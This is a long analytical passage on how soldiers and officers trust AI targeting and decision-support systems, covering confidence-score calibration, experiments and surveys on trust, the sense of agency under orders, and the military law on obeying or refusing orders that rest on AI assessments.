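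These results challenge the common claim that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. But they measure willingness to approve a strike, not the ability to catch a mistake. If participants approved fewer AI recommendations, they may have rejected bad ones, good ones or both. An explanation that makes people approve more strikes is an improvement only if most of the additional strikes are against real targets.

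The findings also seem to conflict with the accounts of officers who told +972 Magazine that they approved Lavender's names in seconds. Both could be accurate, because the participants in an experiment had no superior demanding more targets. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if standing procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the excess trust comes from a decision by senior commanders, not from a bias in the operator. An experiment on individuals can't detect that cause, and better training for operators won't remove it.

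People's own accounts of how much they rely on an AI may also be unreliable. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers on ethical dilemmas in the military, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several said they distrusted a computer's morals. Participants in Holbrook's experiments might have said similar things about a computer's morals, but they rated the robot as better than themselves at the identification task and usually followed its recommendations.

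### What a confidence score can tell the user

Many systems attach a score to each result, like the "0.87" on the vehicles in the farmyard. If the score is well calibrated, meaning that results scored 0.87 are right about 87% of the time, users can rely on it to decide which results need more work. If the scores are too high, users will check too little.

Suppose a program labels 1,000 vehicles as rocket launchers with 90 per cent confidence, but is right only 70 per cent of the time. A user who believes the score expects 100 wrong labels, but there are 300. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the wrong labels and mistakenly reject 10 per cent of the right ones, they miss 120 wrong labels and reject 70 right ones.

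| | Right 90% of the time, as the score implies | Right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels before review | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong labels that reviewers approve | 40 | 120 |
| Right labels that reviewers approve | 810 | 630 |
| Share of approved labels that are wrong | 4.7% | 16% |

Even after a fairly good review, 16 per cent of the approved targets are wrong, which is worse than the 10 per cent the commander would have expected with no review. If the rules also exempt any label above 85 per cent from review, all 300 mistakes go through.

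An individual user would struggle to notice the problem. If she checked ten of these labels, there would be about a 15 per cent chance that nine or ten were right, as the score had led her to expect. Checking a hundred would almost certainly reveal the problem, since about 70 would be right instead of 90. But a targeting officer rarely learns the truth about a hundred targets, and after a strike there may be little left to examine. The developer or the army therefore has to test the program beforehand, in conditions like those where people will use it.

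If testing shows that labels scored at 90 per cent are right only 70 per cent of the time, engineers can make the program display 70 instead. The new number is accurate on average, but it doesn't show which 30 per cent of the labels are wrong. It may also hide differences between places. If half of the vehicles were in open desert, where the program was right 90 per cent of the time, and half were in towns, where it was right 50 per cent of the time, the average would still be 70, but an officer who worked only in towns would see "70 per cent" on labels that were right half the time.

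Even a well-calibrated score applies only to the question the program answers, such as what a vehicle looks like in one photograph, and not to whether attacking the vehicle would be lawful.

### What an explanation adds

An explanation that shows which evidence led to a recommendation is more useful than a score if the user can check that evidence. For example, an officer who reads "this phone contacted three known militants" can ask when the calls took place and whether the phone still belongs to the same man. Given only a score of 83, the officer can do little except accept or distrust it.

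But an explanation usually lists the evidence the software used, and a mistake may come from evidence it never had. The three calls may be real, but the phone may have belonged to the man's brother since last week. A list of true facts could then make the officer more confident in the wrong name. The detail can also make the officer feel that somebody has already checked it.

Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are simplistic or take a lot of effort to understand, especially among people who know little about AI. According to the same research, the most effective designs push users to examine the output critically and verify it independently. An explanation could encourage this by naming the weakest piece of evidence or the date of the newest source. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making users think for a while before they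 see the AI's recommendation, or showing it only when they ask. A similar method reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, though nobody knows whether it would work for targeting under time pressure.

The West Point participants had part of this protection, because they gave their own answer before seeing any advice. An officer who opens a list of suspected militants sees the software's answer first. The experiment may therefore underestimate how strongly such a list influences the people who review it.

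### Errors in the data behind the screen

All of these tests measured whether people use evidence that is, or just was, in front of them. In the easier rounds at West Point, cadets could tell from the wing and tail when the advice was wrong. The Australian trainees could look at what the stranger was holding, and Holbrook's participants had briefly seen the right answer.

The mistake in Minab was different because a planner could not have found it by comparing Maven's display with the database entry. The two did not contradict each other, and the evidence against the label was elsewhere. To find that evidence, someone had to doubt an entry that looked normal and search beyond it.

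Skill at checking an AI's recommendations against a reference doesn't prevent mistakes when the reference is wrong. If the West Point researchers had printed the wrong tail shape on the guide to enemy aircraft, the cadets who compared each picture most carefully with the guide would have made the most consistent mistakes and felt sure of their answers. Advice from a better-informed AI would have looked wrong to them.

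Shereshevsky separates the quality of the underlying data from how people respond to recommendations, and says that data quality needs sustained attention. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* goes further and argues that a last-minute human override is the least trustworthy way to fix an algorithmic system's errors. This claim seems too sweeping for errors a person can see, since the cadets seldom followed wrong advice when they could check it against the picture. The claim is more persuasive for bad data, because by the last minute there is no time to search other sources.

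Testing that ability would require a quite different experiment. Researchers could put several outdated entries into the database for a military exercise, make newer pictures available to anyone who asked, and give the staff hundreds of targets to prepare in a day. They would then count how often somebody asked for the date of an entry or requested a new picture, and how often the correction reached the target list. The people who maintain the database would have to take part too.

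## Trust in AI and in commanders: what service members say and do

Experiments on catching an AI's mistakes test how people respond to a recommendation they can see, but most soldiers never see one. They receive an order, and how willingly they act on it depends on whether they trust the AI behind it, the commander who gave it and the institution they serve.

A soldier trusts a tool if he expects it to work. Trusting a commander means expecting her to be competent and to care what happens to the unit. Trusting an institution includes expecting it to investigate when something goes wrong and to admit its errors. A soldier can have one kind of trust without the others. A drone pilot might distrust the recognition software but fly willingly for a careful major who double-checks it. A launcher crew might trust their captain but doubt that headquarters would tell them if they had hit a school.

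### Why mission command needs trust in the commander

Mission command is the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to decide how. The US Army's 2019 doctrine lists mutual trust among the principles of mission command. A commander who is out of contact has to trust a lieutenant's judgement. The lieutenant has to trust that the task makes sense, and that the commander has weighed the risk to the platoon and will stand by a reasonable decision that turns out badly.

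Suppose a captain tells a lieutenant to seize a bridge so that the enemy can't reinforce a town. The lieutenant finds the bridge already destroyed and enemy trucks crossing a nearby ford, so he blocks the ford. He can do this only because he knows the purpose of the order. If planning software had picked the bridge and the captain didn't know why, she could have passed on the task but not the reason for it, and the lieutenant might have occupied the destroyed bridge and left the ford open.

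Soldiers have always followed some plans they didn't believe in. A War on the Rocks article describes the Vicksburg campaign of the American Civil War, in which General William Sherman doubted Ulysses Grant's plan but did his part, and the plan worked. The article compares this to following a baffling plan from an AI, which poses the same problem as AlphaGo's strange move. But Sherman had fought beside Grant and could judge him as a commander. A subordinate today can judge the commander who adopts an AI's plan, but her record with her own plans is weak evidence about the quality of the AI's plans. He also has to trust her to know when to overrule the AI.

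The Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026), in an issue partly about AI and mission command, calls trust "the foundation of our profession" and warns that autonomy without accountability erodes it. This is a professional conviction that few researchers have tested. Most have instead asked about trust in the AI itself.

### What made officers trust an AI

The most detailed evidence on officers comes from *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed senior officers studying there and at the Naval War College. He reported nearly one hundred high-quality responses in an article for the Modern War Institute. He defined trust as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably.

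He used a conjoint experiment, which asks people to rate whole packages of features instead of one feature at a time. This design can show how much civilian deaths and accuracy each change an officer's overall judgement, whereas almost any officer asked directly would say that both matter.

Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an enemy of similar strength. The descriptions varied in nine ways:

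- whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, such as strikes, intelligence collection or protection
- its precision
- how much control humans had
- how many civilians died
- how many soldiers it saved
- how much it contributed to the mission
- whether US rules, international rules or no rules governed it
- which other country had adopted it

One officer might read about an unregulated airborne strike system that had maximum precision, killed about 20 civilians and saved about 200 soldiers. Several of these features would differ in the next description. Officers rated each technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust).

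Software chose the features at random, so descriptions with maximum precision were otherwise similar, on average, to the rest. Lushenko could therefore attribute the difference in average ratings to precision. He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.25 equals one point on the original scale.

| Change in the description | Effect on trust (0 to 1) | In points on the five-point scale |
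|---|---|---|
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.3 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with humans | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of 0 to 2 | −0.31 | −1.2 |

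Lushenko describes these effects as changes in the probability of trust, but they are easier to understand as changes in the average rating. Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, partly because he varied the number so widely. One officer mentioned a system that could kill 1,000 to 2,000 civilians to save no more than two soldiers. If the worst case had been ten deaths, the effect would probably have been smaller, so the table doesn't prove that officers care three times as much about civilians as about precision.

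Officers trusted systems with shared control more than fully autonomous or manually operated ones. The average rating was 0.68 for shared control and 0.59 for full autonomy. Officers particularly disliked fully autonomous systems used for strikes. Neither the platform nor which other country had adopted the technology made a meaningful difference, even when that country was China or Russia.

Officers in Lushenko's study trusted systems under American regulation almost as much as those under international regulation, which he emphasises. The averages were 0.66 and 0.67 respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant. The officers seem to have cared more that the technology was regulated than who regulated it. Officers who endorsed congressional approval also trusted AI more, though the evidence for this is weaker.

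Officers trusted the system more when rules governed it, even though the descriptions already gave its precision and results. This doesn't fit neatly with a definition of trust as expected performance. Perhaps officers assumed that a regulated system would work better in ways the descriptions left out. They may also have been thinking about who would be held responsible for a mistake.

Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the officers read about army forces using a new technology in a war, and his earlier article describes the findings as evidence about trust on the battlefield. He argues that officers probably apply similar considerations at every level, and suggests that researchers who disagree could write scenarios explicitly about strategy. Until somebody does, the results are better evidence about trust in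 military technology in general than about trust in AI for strategic decisions.

The officers' average trust rating was about 0.65, or 3.6 out of 5, which is on the trusting side of neutral. He stresses that they are sceptical of AI, and their comments support this. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

The descriptions also gave the officers information that nobody has before a real attack, such as how many civilians will die. A launcher crew may never find out. Soldiers therefore usually have to rely on someone else for information about the features that most affected trust in this survey.

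### Supporting a technology without trusting it

Commanders may adopt a tool without trusting it. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko described another survey, conducted at the two war colleges that October. He randomly assigned officers to read about AI that either made battlefield decisions or helped set strategy, under either human or machine oversight. A comparison group read a version that specified neither the AI's role nor the type of oversight. Everyone then rated how much they trusted the technology and how much they supported it.

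Compared with that group, trust was 18.8 per cent lower for strategic AI under machine oversight and 10.5 per cent lower for strategic AI under human oversight. Officers supported battlefield AI under machine oversight more than they trusted it, and the gap was statistically significant. They also supported this use more than the other three, although it has machines supervising combat decisions.

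In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko said that senior officers had been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust". He said their superiors keep telling them that AI will transform war and that the United States must use it to stay ahead.

That may be right, but the survey can't show whether officers were responding to pressure or weighing the risks. An officer could reasonably support an unreliable system because the alternative is slower or puts more soldiers at risk. Commanders have often used equipment that breaks down, bringing spares to compensate. In the same survey, officers who thought that other countries' adoption of AI forced the United States to follow tended to trust it more, while officers with more education trusted it less.

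Either way, the gap matters to the people who receive orders. Lushenko cites research showing that people sometimes trust an AI because they have watched others use it. A sergeant who sees a respected colonel act on a program's recommendations may conclude that she has found it reliable. If she uses it because headquarters expects her to, or because she has nothing better, her use of it is much weaker evidence of its reliability than he thinks.

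### Younger officers in training

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students at American universities to become officers. The cadets trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

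These findings seem less reassuring than the West Point experiment, in which cadets seldom followed wrong advice. But the cadets had a picture of an aircraft to check, while the survey respondents rated technologies they could not try. Someone who reports a lot of trust when surveyed might still reject a bad recommendation on a screen.

Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, also studied cadets in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024). Researchers often assume that young people will trust AI because they grew up with computers. On the podcast, Sparrow said that growing up with computers was not a reason to defer to young people. Such familiarity may help people understand a technology, he argued, but may also make them stop noticing problems that worried their elders. Adam Henschke, a philosopher at the University of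 Twente, added that whether soldiers trust something is a separate question from whether it deserves their trust.

### Measuring trust where equipment breaks

Surveys about hypothetical technology miss field conditions such as mud, fatigue and flat batteries. In 2023 the Pentagon set up a centre for measuring calibrated trust, and an army laboratory working with it observed soldiers using real systems. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that the laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers at six events. Most were infantry, and their job codes covered both enlisted soldiers and officers.

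At a tabletop exercise, 13 soldiers planned attacks without robots, then with the robots the army expects to have in 2030 and in 2040. Other soldiers operated armed drones and four-legged robots in a virtual environment or used new equipment in mock battles. Researchers lived with one group for a month and attached cameras and microphones to the soldiers' uniforms. At several events, researchers asked soldiers about trust before training, after training and after they had used the equipment. Asking repeatedly could show whether trust changes with performance, which a single survey can't do.

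The soldiers saw a lot of how the machines performed during the live-fire event, which ended when all three drones were broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators managed to adjust its sights and complete a round of practice. The researchers regard the broken drones as important evidence about trust, but they have not reported whether the soldiers' ratings fell, or by how much.

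The team concluded that this version of the questionnaire might not clearly measure trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. They had wanted questions that suited combat, so they asked soldiers to compare an AI with a "battle buddy" at jobs such as providing covering fire and not shooting friendly troops. Their analysis of the answers put the questions into four groups. Three made sense, covering whether the device followed the plan and worked, whether it was dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained favourable questions about trust, but the answers to them ran in the wrong direction.

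This also makes the other surveys harder to interpret. Lushenko's single question about trust is easier to answer, but two officers could give it the same rating, one because they believe a robot will work and the other because they believe a good sergeant will be standing next to it.

### Medics and an AI that shares their priorities

An algorithm's performance is a poor basis for trust when no answer is clearly right. A medic with two equally injured patients may have to decide whether to treat a friend or a stranger first. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme called In the Moment to build algorithms that make such decisions as a trusted person would. According to Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, the programme also aims to develop a score for how closely an algorithm matches that person, as a basis for appropriate trust.

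McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 American military medical staff. The team had recruited 75 people, 52 of them combat medics. They first measured how much priority each participant gave to members of their own unit, to who was to blame for the incident, to their own safety, and to leaving a patient to look for others. The participants then saw decisions by AI systems that either shared their priorities or did not, and rated their trust in each system.

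People trusted a system more when its decisions resembled their own. When they had to choose between a system matched to them and an ordinary one, they handed the decision to the matched one 85 per cent of the time.

That preference is strong, but similarity is only modestly correlated with trust. The reported correlations of 0.22 and 0.23 mean that it accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust ratings. Participants had to pick one of two options, so even a small difference in trust can settle the choice. The 85 per cent figure doesn't show that medics would hand over a decision about a real patient if they could make it themselves.

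Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran a related trial at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. It measured participants' priorities at a desk and in virtual reality, then showed them decisions imitating those of a lead medic who did or did not share those priorities. It asked whether they would trust this medic enough to delegate. Participants learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Dstl's March 2026 account, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, reports no results.

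Hiding that the adviser was an AI let the researchers study the effect of shared priorities separately from a general dislike of machines. But a medic in the field would presumably know the advice came from an AI, so the results may overstate how readily people would delegate to it.

The trials may be as much about trust in commanders as trust in tools. Soldiers want a leader who wins, but also one who would make choices they respect. Shared priorities are a doubtful reason for trust, though. A medic who favours his own unit might feel comfortable with an AI that does the same, but a wounded stranger would have good reason to want a different one. And if ten medics have different priorities, a system matched to their leader will not match all of them.

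### Feeling responsible under orders

Trust also depends on whom people see as responsible. A soldier who feels that somebody else is responsible for a decision has less reason to question it. Psychologists have studied this feeling by measuring the sense of agency, the experience of causing one's own actions.

In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) used painful electric shocks to study the sense of agency. Participants could press a key to shock another volunteer and earn a little money. In some rounds they chose freely, and in others an experimenter told them what to do. A tone followed every key press after a short delay, and participants estimated the delay. People tend to judge it shorter when they have acted voluntarily, so a shorter estimate suggests a stronger sense of agency.

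Civilian students gave shorter estimates when they chose freely than when they obeyed orders, but junior officer cadets showed no such difference. It didn't matter whether the orders came from a military officer or a civilian.

In a second experiment, the researchers compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. The senior cadets, who were close to becoming officers, gave shorter estimates when they could choose freely, as the civilians had, but the privates did not. Caspar and colleagues conclude that working as a subordinate may weaken the sense of agency even when people choose freely, and that officer training may strengthen it.

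The timing data support only part of this conclusion. The researchers compared each estimate with that person's own average, so it is hard to tell whether privates felt less agency when free to choose or more when obeying orders. Brain recordings help a little to settle this, because the privates responded more weakly to the tone than the senior cadets did in both conditions. But the tone sounded whether or not anyone received a shock, so a weak response to it doesn't prove that the privates were indifferent to the victim.

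The groups also differed in ways other than their training. The researchers checked whether cadets with a weak sense of agency were more likely to leave, but found that those who stayed had the weaker sense. This counts against dropout as an explanation for the senior cadets' results, but explaining how privates came to differ from them would require following the same recruits for several years.

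*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) tested whether responsibility passes to the person who gives an order. Volunteers took turns as commander, agent and victim. The sense of agency, the feeling that an act is one's own, fell in agents who obeyed orders to give shocks and also in the commanders who gave those orders.

For the preprint *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Adriana Salatino, Arthur Prével, Emilie Caspar and Salvatore Lo Bue asked cadets to play drone operators. The cadets decided whether to attack after considering the enemies present and the risk of harm to others. Only some rounds posed a moral problem. The behaviour of two AI systems influenced the cadets' moral decisions, and the cadets said they felt less responsible when they interacted with either system.

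The indirect measure instead showed a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult rounds. The cadets may have felt closely involved in the action while blaming themselves less for it. An officer at headquarters therefore can't assume that an operator who seems absorbed in the task also feels responsible for the result. The experiment didn't include a commander, so it can't show whether an order based on AI advice would further weaken that sense of responsibility.

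### The rank and file are mostly missing

Researchers have done the least work on the people most likely to act without seeing the evidence. Lushenko surveyed senior officers and people training to become officers, and Salatino's team tested cadets. The shock experiment included 27 privates but did not involve AI. Many of the American medics were probably enlisted, but they saw the AI's decisions and could compare them with their own. A gun crew that receives a coordinate can't make that comparison. The field programme included ordinary infantry soldiers but has not yet published their levels of trust.

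None of these studies examined whether enlisted personnel would trust an order less if they knew that software had suggested the target, or whether a trusted sergeant or captain would make up for doubts about the software. Privates might be more deferential than officers, as the shock experiment tentatively suggests, or more sceptical, because they have to carry the equipment when it breaks. The evidence for either guess is too weak to base a policy on.

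No one can say how service members have reacted to the withheld report on Minab, either. It may have damaged their trust in the institution, or most may never have thought about it.

### Reliable tools or honest institutions

According to one account, armed forces can keep trust only if their equipment works and people train with it. Lushenko's results best support this account, since officers responded strongly to precision and to harm. The West Point cadets also gave more attention to advice when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. But training doesn't always raise trust, and it shouldn't when the equipment is poor. A soldier who saw three drones break in one exercise would be right to trust them less.

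On the other account, trust survives when leaders are open about errors and someone visibly answers for them. The effect of regulation in the conjoint experiment supports part of this. So does a comment from an officer who wanted accuracy above 95 per cent from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable", which suggests the officer would accept somewhat lower accuracy if a human were accountable. Sparrow made a similar point on the podcast, saying that computers will not stand trial for war crimes or explain to a family why their son has died.

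But rules that apply before an attack are different from honesty after one, and none of these studies told soldiers about an error and then compared the effects of open and secret inquiries. There is direct but limited experimental evidence that performance builds trust, while the case for openness rests more on argument than on measurement.

The argument is a good one, because soldiers often can't observe performance for themselves. Suppose a targeting program is wrong about one target in ten, and a launcher crew fires at 40 of its targets. On average, four will be wrong. If nobody tells the crew, all 40 missions will look successful and their confidence will keep growing. If headquarters investigates and tells them about the errors, they will trust the program less, and their trust will be more accurate. Their trust in headquarters might also fall, or it might rise because headquarters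 told them. An army that wants soldiers' trust to match the program's accuracy has to accept that they will trust the program less, whatever happens to their trust in headquarters.

An army has reason to be careful about what it publishes, because openness can help an enemy find weaknesses and can expose commanders to blame before an inquiry has settled the facts. These are weaker reasons for keeping its own people uninformed. The US Army taught its operators about the Patriot shootdowns, while Central Command reportedly kept its interviews about Minab from most of its staff.

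## Refusing an order that rests on an AI assessment

A pilot who distrusts a strike order may still have to carry it out, because military law punishes disobedience and allows refusal only in narrow circumstances. *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* (Walker-Munro, 2023) examines whether AI changes those circumstances. The paper uses a scenario posted by the Australian War College, in which an air force pilot relying on sensor data and AI assessments follows an order to attack a target, and the order proves to be unlawful.

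### The strike on the bridge

The scenario is almost certainly The Forge's *Striking Blind* (2021), a short story set in 2040. The two-person crew of an Australian jet over the Philippines controls four armed drones. A decision-support system called MANDELA turns a track on the crew's map red when it recommends an attack, which a commander must approve. In its first strike, the crew kills 32 fighters advancing on a friendly patrol.

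Headquarters then reports six "technicals", or armed trucks, on a bridge at the edge of a small town. Cloud hides the bridge, and the drones' radar classes the vehicles as probable technicals with a score of 76 per cent. The controller at headquarters asks the crew to check the target for civilians, and they answer that they can't get a camera under the cloud. The tracks turn red, and the leading vehicle starts to move north. After several minutes of discussion at headquarters, the controller clears the attack. The bombs kill 93 refugees and wound 106. A survivor later says that one separatist had been standing in a truck and firing into the air to stop families from crossing.

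MANDELA partly relied on phone and internet signals to locate civilians. The separatists had destroyed the phones in the area, and the system had learned to treat a foreign power's fake civilian signals as normal background. The crew had no way of knowing this, but they knew that nobody had seen the bridge, that it was beside a town, and that headquarters had asked for a visual check and gone ahead without one. Still, the officer controlling the drones had never seen MANDELA make a mistake.

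### The duty to obey

In the United States, the maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a superior commissioned officer is five years in prison, or death in wartime, according to The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025). In Australia, service members must use their "utmost exertions" to carry out orders in operations against the enemy, as Walker-Munro explains in a summary of his article.

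Only lawful orders are binding, but under the American Manual for Courts-Martial, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and anyone who disobeys it does so at their own peril. A military judge decides afterwards whether the order was lawful. If the judge rules that it was, a pilot who refused it cannot use her sincere conscience as a defense.

The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which the Orders Project reprints, requires troops to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war, such as an order to fire on shipwrecked people. But troops don't have to screen orders for doubtful legal points, and they may presume an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge that it isn't. Australian law has a similar presumption for orders that a superior gives within their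 professional competence.

### From the lifeboats to My Lai

In June 1918 a German submarine torpedoed the *Llandovery Castle*, a hospital ship, off Ireland. Its commander, Helmut Patzig, suspected that the ship was carrying American airmen. He questioned survivors, found no proof, and then had his crew fire on the lifeboats. Germany's supreme court tried two of his officers at Leipzig in 1921, but Patzig avoided trial. The judges accepted that a subordinate can normally assume an order is lawful, but they convicted the officers because everyone knew that killing defenceless people in lifeboats was against the law. They sentenced each officer to four years in prison.

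The court convicted the officers for the attack on the lifeboats, not for torpedoing the ship. A junior officer could hardly have established whether airmen were hidden on board, but he could see the people in the boats.

The best-known American case followed the massacre at My Lai in South Vietnam in March 1968, when US soldiers killed between 350 and 500 civilians. Lieutenant William Calley had ordered his men to herd villagers into a ditch and shoot them. At his court-martial he testified that his company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had told him to kill every living thing there and had said the village held only Viet Cong fighters. Medina denied giving these orders. Ford (2017), a former military prosecutor, recounts the case in *When Can a Soldier Disobey an Order?*

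The Court of Military Review held that an unlawful order excuses a subordinate unless he knew it was unlawful or "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" (quoted in Deccan Herald) would have known it under the circumstances. The judges reasoned that Calley failed this test because even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam would have known that it was illegal to slaughter people who plainly could not defend themselves.

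If Calley's account of Medina's words was true, the order he received rested on a false statement of fact, as the order to bomb the bridge did. He could tell it was false because the villagers were standing in front of him. A gun crew ten miles away, given the coordinates of My Lai and told that only Viet Cong were there, would have had no reason to refuse. If the crew had killed the same villagers, it would have had a good defence.

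### The rules in force

The superior orders defence is the claim that a soldier is not criminally liable because they were following an order. Most modern versions depend on both what the soldier knew and how obvious the illegality was. *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* gives the full text of Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty. The University of Nottingham's *Manifestly unlawful order* includes a nearly identical provision for war crimes from Australia's Criminal Code.

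| Rule | When obedience excuses an unlawful act |
|---|---|
| Rome Statute, Article 33 | The soldier had a legal duty to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. |
| US Rule for Courts-Martial 916(d) | The soldier did not know the order was unlawful, and a person of ordinary sense and understanding would not have known. |
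| Australia, war crimes | The same three conditions as in Article 33. |
| Australia, military discipline | The soldier did not know the order was unlawful and could not reasonably have been expected to know. |
| Germany, Military Penal Code | The soldier did not realise that the act was unlawful, and this was not obvious from the circumstances known to him or her. |

The Australian disciplinary rule may be harder on experts, because an order need not look outrageous to everyone if a pilot with specialist training should have seen the problem. The German rule refers to the circumstances the subordinate knew, and a pilot given only a coordinate knows little that could make illegality obvious. Vallini (2026) points out in *Guidance orders, coercive orders* that Germany also doesn't treat a crime as justified because someone ordered it. The soldier may escape punishment, but the act is still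 wrong and the victim is still allowed to resist it.

Article 33 of the Rome Statute was a compromise. Some states at the negotiations wanted no defence of superior orders for international crimes, while others, chiefly the United States, wanted one for soldiers who have to decide quickly on little information. The article allows the defence for war crimes but not for genocide or crimes against humanity.

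The International Criminal Court first discussed the article in its judgment against Al Hassan, a member of the armed group that had occupied Timbuktu. Fin-Jasper Langmack, a German foreign ministry official writing in a private capacity, criticises the judgment in Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*. The judges said the defence covers only people who commit a crime themselves, not those who assist or contribute. On that reading, a pilot who drops a bomb might be able to use the defence but a technician who helped prepare the attack could not, even though the technician may have had even less access to the evidence. Langmack found no sign that the treaty's drafters intended this. The judges' interpretation did not affect the outcome, since Al Hassan's lawyers had offered nothing to support the defence.

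### A hospital, a coordinate and an old photograph

Suppose the pilot receives an order to strike a building with a large red cross on its roof, and the order identifies the building as a hospital. Ford lists orders to attack hospitals among those that are palpably illegal. The pilot has to refuse, whether or not an AI recommended the target.

An order to attack a hospital becomes harder for a pilot to judge if her commander adds that software has found an enemy command post in the basement. A hospital can lose its protection when the enemy uses it for harmful acts outside its medical role, but normally only after the enemy has ignored a warning. Whether the order is lawful then depends partly on something the pilot can't see. She still knows that the building is a hospital, so she has a strong reason to ask who confirmed the command post and whether anybody gave the warning.

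Suppose the order contains only a coordinate, a weapon and a time. It comes through the correct channel from an officer entitled to give it, and striking a coordinate is a normal military task. The site turns out to be a school. Under every rule in the table, the pilot can say that she did not know the order was unlawful and could not have known from its contents.

A soldier who obeys an order based on a mistaken AI assessment may not need the superior orders defence. Vallini describes a pilot who bombs a site that his superior has called a depot for missile launchers. Only civilians live there, but the pilot can't perceive this. He has made a mistake of fact, which Article 32 of the ICC's *Rome Statute* covers separately from superior orders. He did not intend to attack civilians, so he lacks the state of mind that the crime requires. This is true whether the mistake came from an order,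 a faulty database or his own observation.

Vallini adds that such mistakes are rare, because an order normally guides soldiers instead of deceiving them and armies try hard to get their facts right. This may be too optimistic when software selects targets quickly. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, as the sources on Lavender reported, the system will regularly produce orders based on mistaken facts, even though nobody is trying to deceive the crew.

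In the third case, the order describes the building as a barracks, but the attached photograph is seven years old. The photograph's age alone doesn't make the order illegal, since many barracks stay in place for decades. But if the pilot remembers seeing a playground there last month, she has a specific reason to think the description is wrong. That makes the presumption of lawfulness much weaker, and she should ask before she attacks.

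If headquarters replies that a drone filmed soldiers there this morning and that the playground is next door, she can reasonably go ahead. If headquarters replies that nobody has looked since the photograph and there is no time to look now, the order still isn't as plainly criminal as the one at My Lai, but she can no longer say she had no idea civilians might be there. The US manual protects someone without "specific knowledge to the contrary", and lawyers could argue about whether one memory of a playground counts as knowledge.

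### Why doubt can be more dangerous than carelessness

International criminal law generally does not punish a subordinate for negligence. Vallini writes that the pilot at the supposed depot would not be liable even if he could have spotted the mistake by paying more attention. A pilot who suspected that civilians lived there and attacked anyway could be liable, because some courts treat knowingly accepting such a risk as a form of intent, called *dolus eventualis*, although Vallini says it would not be enough under the Rome Statute.

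This gives a cautious pilot a perverse incentive not to ask about the photograph, because her ignorance protects her. If she asks and gets a poor answer, the recording of her question becomes evidence that she had doubts. She might then be court-martialed for disobedience if she refuses, or accused of accepting the risk of killing civilians if she obeys.

Disciplinary law partly corrects this, because it can punish carelessness. Under American military law, neglect of duty that causes a death carries up to 18 months in prison. But prosecutors have to show that the pilot had a duty to check, and according to the Pentagon's manual, troops don't have to screen their orders.

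Training can also change what a court expects of a pilot. After guards abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, some said they had been following orders, and a general had authorised several interrogation methods that the army's manual did not allow. Ford argues that soldiers who worked with detainees should have known the manual, so a guard who pleaded ignorance would be admitting to another failure of duty. Similarly, a pilot trained to know that MANDELA finds civilians through their phones might have to explain why she didn't ask about a town where the phones had gone silent. An untrained pilot would have a better excuse, which would reward an air force for teaching its crews less.

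### Should the pilot have to ask?

Those who find the present test adequate can point out that it was never meant to make soldiers, such as the aircrew flying a mission, check the intelligence behind it, which is the job of analysts and commanders. Ford writes that when a commander reasonably judges a target to be worth the risk to civilians, subordinates must carry out the order even if they would have decided differently. Vallini argues that international law can't make disobedience the normal rule in an organisation that depends on prompt obedience, partly because discipline keeps soldiers alive.

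A specific doubt is a much better reason to stop than the mere involvement of AI, because general suspicion would stop many good orders along with the bad ones. In an invented example, a crew receives 40 strike orders, and 4 have the wrong target. If the crew refuses all 40 because AI can be wrong, it prevents 4 mistakes and 36 lawful attacks. But suppose 8 of the orders rest on old data, including 3 of the 4 with the wrong target. If the crew asked about those 8 and headquarters found the errors, it would prevent 3 mistakes and only delay 5 lawful attacks.

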